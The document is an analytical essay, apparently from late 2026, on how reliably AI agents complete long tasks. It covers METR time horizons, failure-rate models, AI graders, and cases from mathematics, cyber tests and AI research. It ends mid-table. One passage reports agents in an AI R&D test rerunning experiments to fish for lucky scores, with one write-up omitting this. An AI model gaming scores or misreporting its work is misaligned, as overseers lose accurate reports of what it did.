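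Experiments with robots support the idea of training on sequences. Ordinary training resets the scene after each short episode, so the agent gets no practice working in the mess it made earlier. *CRONOS* (2026) compared this with training that goes longer between resets, then tested the resulting policies on four tasks in a row. Policies from both kinds of training did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one robot-control model succeeded 40 percent of the time when trained with longer gaps between resets and 26 percent with ordinary training. The gap in success rates widened by the fourth task.

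Old experience can also mislead an agent when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on what they had learned in an earlier task, and sometimes changed the tool in between. Out-of-date experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points if the earlier work was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points if it was in notes or a saved script. The agents nearly always entered the right content, such as the right participants, but many of their notes described how to enter it in the old version of the tool.

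Discarding earlier work can also hurt an agent's performance. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, reset the working environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well. Some of this would happen by chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same scores they then compared. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), research agents that kept old work between tasks found valid solutions sooner, but their final results weren't consistently better.

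### Building the missing simulators

If a task has no simulator, developers can try having an AI system write one. This already works for code. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent by reinforcement learning alone, on synthetic tasks in about 1,500 software environments. The system generated new tasks during training, at the limit of what the agent could currently learn. Copying a website is similar, because the copy is a program. Patel adds that rebuilding complex applications would give agents good coding practice.

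In a more speculative version, which Patel calls *dreaming*, an agent would build a simulation of its own workplace and rehearse there. A precedent is the game-playing program EfficientZero, which would probably beat a novice after both had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. But Atari games have fixed rules, whereas a simulated shop needs simulated customers. If these are more patient or gullible than real ones, the agent will learn to rely on that.

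An older approach keeps the real environment and teaches the agent to reset it. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains one policy to attempt a task and another to return everything to the starting position. A simulated robot learned to catch a ball in a cup this way, while a robot without the second policy never learned to catch it from below the cup. The second policy can't undo everything, however. A simulated walker that jumps off a cliff can't return without a hard reset from the simulator, which isn't available in a business.

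### Learning from deployment

An agent that can't practise beforehand could learn while it works. The simplest way is to keep everything it sees in its context window. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a large enough window might hold six months of the agent's experience. Chen and colleagues (2026) propose training agents directly to learn this way, using long sequences in which the agent alternates between solving tasks and updating its record of what it has learned about the environment.

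Memory is the main obstacle to keeping an agent's experience in its context. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. In pretraining, the same model stored about 0.075 bits per token in its parameters, roughly 35 million times less. Newer designs compress the context, but Patel doubts that an agent can keep adding raw experience to it forever and argues that lasting knowledge has to go into the parameters.

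Some products already update their models' parameters from use. Cursor's code-completion model learns which suggested edits programmers accept, using data from more than 400 million requests a day. This works because every request involves the same prediction, whether the programmer will accept an edit. But the facts that matter in one business may come up only a few times, far too rarely for a model to learn them through ordinary gradient updates.

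Patel's preferred candidate is on-policy self-distillation, which is the on-policy distillation described earlier with the model as its own teacher. The teacher is the model with a week of work in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training the student to match the teacher's predictions moves the week's lessons into the parameters. This method needs no checkable result, but the student can learn only what the teacher inferred from the work, including any mistaken lessons.

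Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, users might approve or reject a week of an agent's work, and the model would learn from the weeks they approved. Each user would provide one bit of feedback a week. This feedback would also reward work that looks good at the end of the week, whether or not it turns out well a year later.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further, arguing that learning should never stop. They make this argument in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about their company, Oak Lab. Under their *big world hypothesis*, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it has to keep revising as its circumstances change. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data a big mistake.

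The usual objection is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites old skills. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with ideas from the continual backpropagation algorithm. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but it has not yet done so. The case against synthetic data also seems too strong for software, where agents such as FrogNano have learned from it. It is more persuasive for a shop or an election, where the simulator would have to predict how people behave.

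An agent that learns continually still has to work out which of its decisions made the shop profitable, and with only one shop it can't see how other decisions would have turned out. A model running a thousand shops could try different prices in different places and compare the results, even though the shops differ. Comparing election campaigns this way wouldn't help much, because there are too few of them and they differ too much from each other.

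## Measuring how reliably agents complete long tasks

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a sensible measure when a test can pick out a successful attempt, as it can for a bug fix. An agent that runs a shop cannot redo a bad year, so the shop's owner cares more about the chance that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that chance is pᵏ. An agent with a 90 percent pass rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in six attempts, but has only a 53 percent chance of succeeding in all six.

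METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measurements of how agents' success depends on task length. It estimates an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until May 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. METR had no usable measurement for 29 percent of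 the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

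$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and the 80 percent horizon is therefore h(1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when the model came out. Those two readings imply a slope of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 26 percent of eight-hour ones.

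The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers came to each task without background knowledge, much like a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

The time horizon also differs from the number of dependent steps in a task, though the two are related. METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But two tasks that each take a person two hours can differ greatly in how many steps must succeed.

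### The newest estimates and the 16-hour limit

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR ran short of hard tasks. METR (2026) said in January that its suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. None of those tasks was longer than about 30 hours.

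| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – | – |

The last row comes from a newer set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra and reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was seven months.

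Time horizon estimates become imprecise near the limit of what a task suite can measure. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. This is partly because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve and make it cross 50 percent later. METR tested this by counting all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled.

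The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The times recorded for the longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably overestimates, as the highest of many noisy measurements usually are.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But one plausible error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

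### A constant chance of failure

Why should an agent that can do eight hours of work be unable to do sixteen? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are measured in human working time, and one failure ruins the attempt. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. In general,

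$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h \,\log_2(1/p)$$

The 50 percent horizon h works like a radioactive half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that has to get 40 parts right in a row, with minutes in place of parts. This model needs only one number per agent, while METR's curve needs two.

If an agent's 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, multiplying by log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, gives an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours. For 99 percent, the factor is 0.0145, which gives 14 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate shortens the horizon about tenfold, so if the agent has to succeed 999 times in 1,000, it could be trusted with tasks that take a human a little under a minute and a half.

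Ord's model predicts that every agent's 50 percent horizon is 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9 was close enough that Ord attributed the difference to noise, but GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 is harder to reconcile with the model. A ratio above 3.1 means that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

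Ord later accepted this. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data with the *Weibull distribution*, which adds one parameter:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

Here λ sets the overall scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. At k = 0.6, the predicted ratio between the two horizons is 6.6. The table compares the two models for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

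| | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Longest task at 90% success | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The two models agree exactly at 50 percent reliability, but at 99 percent they differ by a factor of about 17 on how long a task the agent can complete. Ord calls the 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, yet Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

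Even the ratio of 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. If both extremes applied to this model, its ratio would be about 3.4, close to what Ord first predicted. A single model's ratio is therefore weak evidence, and the case against a constant rate depends on the consistent pattern across many models.

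Both versions imply that agents become reliable at tasks of a given length well after they reach 50 percent success. METR found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons double at almost the same pace. If the 99 percent horizon does too, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will go from 50 to 99 percent success on tasks of a given length in about 22 months under the constant rate and about three years under the falling rate.

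People's success rates drop more slowly with task length than agents' do. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed only 0.4 percent of the time at 12 hours (eight half-lives), but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Their estimated k is about 0.37. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but points out that the human curve pools testers of different ability. Stronger testers account for a larger share of the successes on longer tasks, which flattens the curve even if each person fails at a constant rate.

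### The same tasks fail every time

The same pooling can happen with tasks. Suppose a suite contains equal numbers of two kinds of task, and in each hour an agent fails half of its remaining attempts on one kind and 5 percent on the other. At the start, the average failure rate is 27.5 percent an hour. After three hours, most of the surviving attempts are on the easier kind, and the average has dropped to about 11 percent, although neither rate has changed. METR's data record only whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent becomes more dependable as it gets further into a task.

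METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its reliability depends heavily on the task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

All six runs agreed on about two thirds of the tasks, far more than Ord's model predicts if every task of the same length carries the same risk. At exactly 2 hours 17 minutes, each run would have a 50 percent chance of success, so six runs would all succeed or all fail on only one task in 32. At 90 minutes and at three hours, they would agree on no more than about 7 percent of tasks.

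Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60 percent if runs were independent and their success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human. That baseline is high because the suite contains many tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

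An agent's 50 percent success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks it can do, and only partly chance variation between runs, so retrying has limited benefit. Six attempts at GPT-5's horizon solve about two thirds of the tasks, whereas independent attempts with a 50 percent chance each would solve 98 percent. A user who finds that the agent can do a particular recurring job has more reason to rely on it than the 50 percent figure suggests, at least while the job stays the same. But an agent that passes six out of six runs could still have a failure rate of several percent.

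Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and compared it with the time humans need to complete the task. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Among longer tasks, there could be another range where difficulty hardly changes, or one where it rises unusually fast. The relationship may not hold for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

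### Messier work

METR's standard tasks are easier than most jobs because they are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. Ord adds that the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else and that limits on resources are lax. METR calls work without these simplifications *messy*. Its 2025 study found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. In follow-up work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

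Code review shows one reason for the drop. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench, citing poor code quality and broken project conventions. If an agent passes the tests 80 percent of the time and maintainers accept half of those changes, only 40 percent of its attempts end in a usable fix. Its 80 percent horizon would mislead anyone who wants to merge the code. More attempts wouldn't necessarily help, because the tests don't separate acceptable changes from the others.

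METR's November update tried to measure judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results are hard to turn into a doubling time because there are so few grades and they depend so much on the graders.

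Developers have begun to publish figures from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. An average across all the work would hide large differences between tasks, since agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

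Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam puts the METR-style 80 percent horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times Google's for the same models. In another comparison, for 1 September, the best model's extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI put the 80 percent horizon at about 12 minutes.

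The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam's larger numbers are extrapolations from Epoch AI's index of general capability, not METR measurements, so some of the difference may be conversion error. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. METR screens its tasks for such faults, while an employee can easily ask for something impossible. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so its measured horizon would be shorter than on METR's suite even if its skill were the same.

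The two figures from OpenAI may reflect something like this. Agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on tasks of around three hours but reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Under Ord's constant rate, success would already have fallen to 46 percent on tasks of about 42 minutes. Apparently, many of the failures would remain even if the tasks were shorter. Impossible requests would cause such failures, as would requests that need knowledge the agent lacks.

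### Length or unfamiliarity

METR's figures don't show whether an agent failed a ten-hour task due to its length or its unfamiliarity, because longer tasks usually also involve more tools, libraries and ideas that the agent may never have practised with.

The figures also don't measure how familiar the tasks already were to the models. METR keeps most of its suite private, but the statements and solutions of about 15 percent of the tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. For most models, leaving these tasks out changed the 50 percent horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving them out cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks. On four of them, success rates rose from 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 100, 100, 86 and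 100 percent for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the jump mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result, and notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at tasks like these, which involve optimising a program or model. Even when a task is kept private, a model's undisclosed training tasks may include hundreds of similar optimisation problems.

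Running the same task several times gives some evidence about why an agent fails. Mixed results suggest that the agent has the necessary skills but sometimes makes mistakes, and this kind of failure is more common on longer tasks. If the agent fails every time, there is probably something in the task it can't do, though the cause could be difficulty, unfamiliarity or a fault in the task.

A more direct test would start the agent from a good position halfway through the task, as Lan and colleagues did with agents in games. If the failure rate is constant, an agent that completes a two-hour task half the time should complete the second hour alone about 71 percent of the time. If it still failed every run, length would not explain the failures. Evaluators could then give it the same second half in a programming language or tool that it knows well, keeping the required reasoning unchanged. If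 it succeeded, that would suggest that unfamiliarity caused the earlier failures.

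## Predicting which tasks agents will do reliably

GPT-5 passed some of METR's tasks every time and failed others of the same length every time, so someone with a new job for an agent would like to know in advance which way it will go. A common argument offers a rule:

1. Agents become reliable at what they practise heavily.
2. Heavy practice needs tasks that developers can check automatically and replay cheaply.
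3. The skills that agents gain this way transfer only partly to other work.
4. Much valuable work can be neither checked nor replayed.

If all four are true, agents' reliability at that work will lag behind their reliability at mathematics and code. Dwarkesh Patel and Timothy B. Lee each defend a version of this argument. It doesn't specify how long the lag will be, so either six months or twenty years would be consistent with it.

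### Toner's two questions

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much progress on automatically graded tasks spills over to other tasks. Wider automatic grading would let developers train agents on more kinds of work, while strong spillover would make much of that training unnecessary. Writing soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, Toner argued that AI could keep advancing rapidly only with wider automatic grading, strong spillover, or both.

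Toner guesses that automatic grading will spread to some new fields, though these will be a small share of what people want AI to do. Models trained in those fields would then need only small, hand-made sets of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands, to do excellent work in others. Toner doesn't know how broad each set can be. Developers will need relatively few sets if one can teach a model to manage an online business, but they may never finish making them if booking a flight and scheduling a meeting each need their own.

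### Practice that leaves gaps

The idea that practice makes agents reliable holds up if it refers to practice in particular situations rather than at a whole activity. KataGo had played far more Go than any person, but it had hardly ever practised the positions that the ring attack relies on, and it lost to that attack.

That makes the rule harder to apply. "Fixing bugs" covers a huge range of situations, and a user can't look up which of them an agent encountered in training. The premise is also safer to assume when nobody is looking for situations the agent handles badly.

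### Rubrics and AI graders

Automatic grading lets developers give a model more practice by adding computing power. Toner notes that if a person has to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and complicated tasks need graders with rarer skills.

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner's example is whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance, which someone has to test in a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is quick.

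Developers are trying to make up for the shortage of checkable tasks by using *rubrics* (written lists of what good work must contain) and language models as graders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how developers hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks, write solutions and specify the rewards. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) People still wrote most rubrics at the time, but some companies were trying to have models write them.

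A grader doesn't need to be able to do the work. Toner, for example, can tell a professional logo from an amateur one without being able to design either. Kokotajlo and colleagues, whom Toner quotes, forecast that models will learn to judge the quality of work well enough for training to extend well beyond mathematics and code.

The difficulty is that nothing guarantees that a grader's verdict tracks what people care about. Small errors also do far more damage when success is rare. Suppose an AI grader accepts all correct work and 5 percent of incorrect work. If the agent's pass rate is p, the share of rewards that go to correct work is

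$$\frac{p}{p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If a grader accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of incorrect ones, an agent that solves a task in 50 percent of its attempts gets 95 percent of its rewards for correct solutions. If the agent solves the task in only 1 percent of attempts, that share falls to 17 percent, so training mostly reinforces incorrect solutions that the grader accepted. An imperfect grader can therefore help improve a skill the agent already has, but it is much less useful for finding a first success.

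Rubrics also don't make a task replayable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. An expert can grade such a plan in an afternoon, so developers could train on thousands of them, but the grades wouldn't show whether the businesses make money. The model estimated a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, and Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch.

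### The bet on variety

AI companies are betting that an agent trained in enough different environments will become a general problem-solver. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Other suppliers built copies of Slack, Salesforce or Gmail. Developers can combine these into a longer task in which, for example, a Slack message changes the request halfway through.

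Some of what agents learn this way should be useful almost anywhere. Toner's examples are noticing a mistake and going back, and dividing a problem into smaller ones. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, another forecaster Toner quotes, expected reasoning models to become superhuman in areas where answers can be checked, and to beat earlier models in many fields where they can't.

Mollick's tests somewhat support the bet. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, and there seem to be no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six working games on the first try. The job required familiar skills, reading code and writing small programs, on an unfamiliar device.

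The model needed more help when Mollick asked for a website recreating a poetry course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but didn't identify any of them on its own. Its skill at research and programming had transferred to this task better than its judgment about what a reader would enjoy.

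The transfer experiments support the same conclusion. Small models made modest gains, while large models that already had many of the necessary skills improved more broadly. These results don't rule out the companies' bet, because nobody outside the companies has tested it at full scale. Outsiders also can't easily tell when the bet has succeeded. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research agent is good at web research, but OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks, and Toner couldn't tell whether its success came from spillover or from a new way of grading.

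### Splitting up the work

Even if nobody can check a project as a whole, people may be able to check its parts, as Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and dividing the work among several people would be hopeless because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labor nearly always has milestones and separate teams. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

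Checking each part of a long project would make an agent much more likely to get the whole project right. Suppose a project has 40 parts and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. Without checks, all 40 are right only 1.5 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a test catches nine out of ten faulty parts, and the agent redoes any part that fails until it passes. About 1.1 percent of the accepted parts are then faulty, and the whole project comes out right 64 percent of the time.

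Splitting a project into smaller tasks assumes that correct parts add up to a correct whole. Cotra doubts that splitting will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the larger picture that the list of tickets leaves out. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. An agent could check a shop's lease for errors, but no test on the day of signing shows whether the street will have enough customers.

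Another objection is that much professional work already comes in gradeable pieces. OpenAI's GDPval, which Kourabi and Patel describe, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return for a fictitious person. Experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human professional's about 71 percent of the time. But each task comes with instructions and the necessary files, so somebody has already split up the work. Kourabi and Patel consider the tasks unusually specific, and expect models to assist experts in fields like consulting before replacing them. They are less optimistic about call-centre workers, whose tasks are short and repetitive.

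### Proofs, break-ins and a failed invention

The best evidence for this argument comes from mathematics in 2026. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Hundreds more results followed in October. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur.

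Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day, although nobody yet understood how it worked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what they had to establish, including that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Few other kinds of work this large can be checked so quickly.

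Breaking into a simulated computer network is also easy to check and repeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest such test, a network designed with no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

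Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A live defender would make the task less like practice, since people react in ways a simulation may not reproduce.

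Agents did much worse at inventing a way to train AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to devise a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

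Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns.

This evidence supports the argument less clearly than it seems to, because the goal was a measurable score and the obstacle was the amount of compute needed for practice. If a single attempt takes 3,000 GPU-hours, a GRPO group of sixteen attempts takes 48,000, and that group supplies only its share of one update. The scores were also noisy enough for an agent to gain from luck, which can't happen with a Lean proof.

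The models differed too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed 15 percent here, also failed every attempt at the institute's network. GPT-6 Astra allows a fairer comparison because it took both tests. It broke into the network in every attempt it finished, but fell short of SDPO's full gain even though its training had apparently included the paper. Knowing the idea was not enough, so the task's novelty can't have been the only difficulty. Running long, expensive experiments was also hard.

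### Whether a new proof is out of distribution

If agents can prove what no human has proved, unfamiliar tasks might seem to be no longer a problem, since no training text could have contained the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, said in March that problems like the Riemann hypothesis were prized partly because solving them would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

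But a familiar kind of task can have a new answer. Alpöge's proof had the same rules of inference and standard of success as any other Lean proof, though its subject and, above all, its length were unfamiliar. Torres summarises reporting in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so at least its ingredients were largely in the literature.

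Some successes may also depend on human guidance. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and an expert who steers a model away from dead ends may supply some of the judgment it lacks. Such guidance can't explain most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt.

The proof is far from the training distribution in some respects and within it in others. It shows that agents can go far beyond known results when the rules stay fixed and every step can be tested, but it is little evidence about work where the rules change or nobody can say what counts as success. Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The case for calling the proof out of distribution will be much stronger if mathematicians find a new kind of concept in the 17 million lines, not just a new combination of old ones.

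### What the forecasters missed

Arguments about what AI can't do have often proved wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| What they were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
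| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems (survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

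Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but in mathematics that gap closed within months. Predicting unreliability from novelty alone would have been a mistake, and it would have been better to look at whether answers could be checked.

Three of the four misses in the table concern mathematics and code, where the argument implies fast progress, so they don't contradict its ordering of tasks. The fourth, revenue, is harder to reconcile with the argument because customers were paying for something, though much of that may have been help with code. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits the argument, but slow adoption of agents that already work well would also explain it.

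Lags have sometimes ended quickly, so predictions of how long one will last should still be cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the institute's network, but its successor did so every time it finished a run. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. Both tasks are replayable, and nobody has yet seen a similar jump in work that can't be replayed.

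### Six kinds of work

The ranking below is based on this argument and rates how reliably agents working alone can do six kinds of work as of December 2026. The ratings are rough judgments, and a single new model could change the middle ones.

| Work | Expected reliability | What would overturn the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
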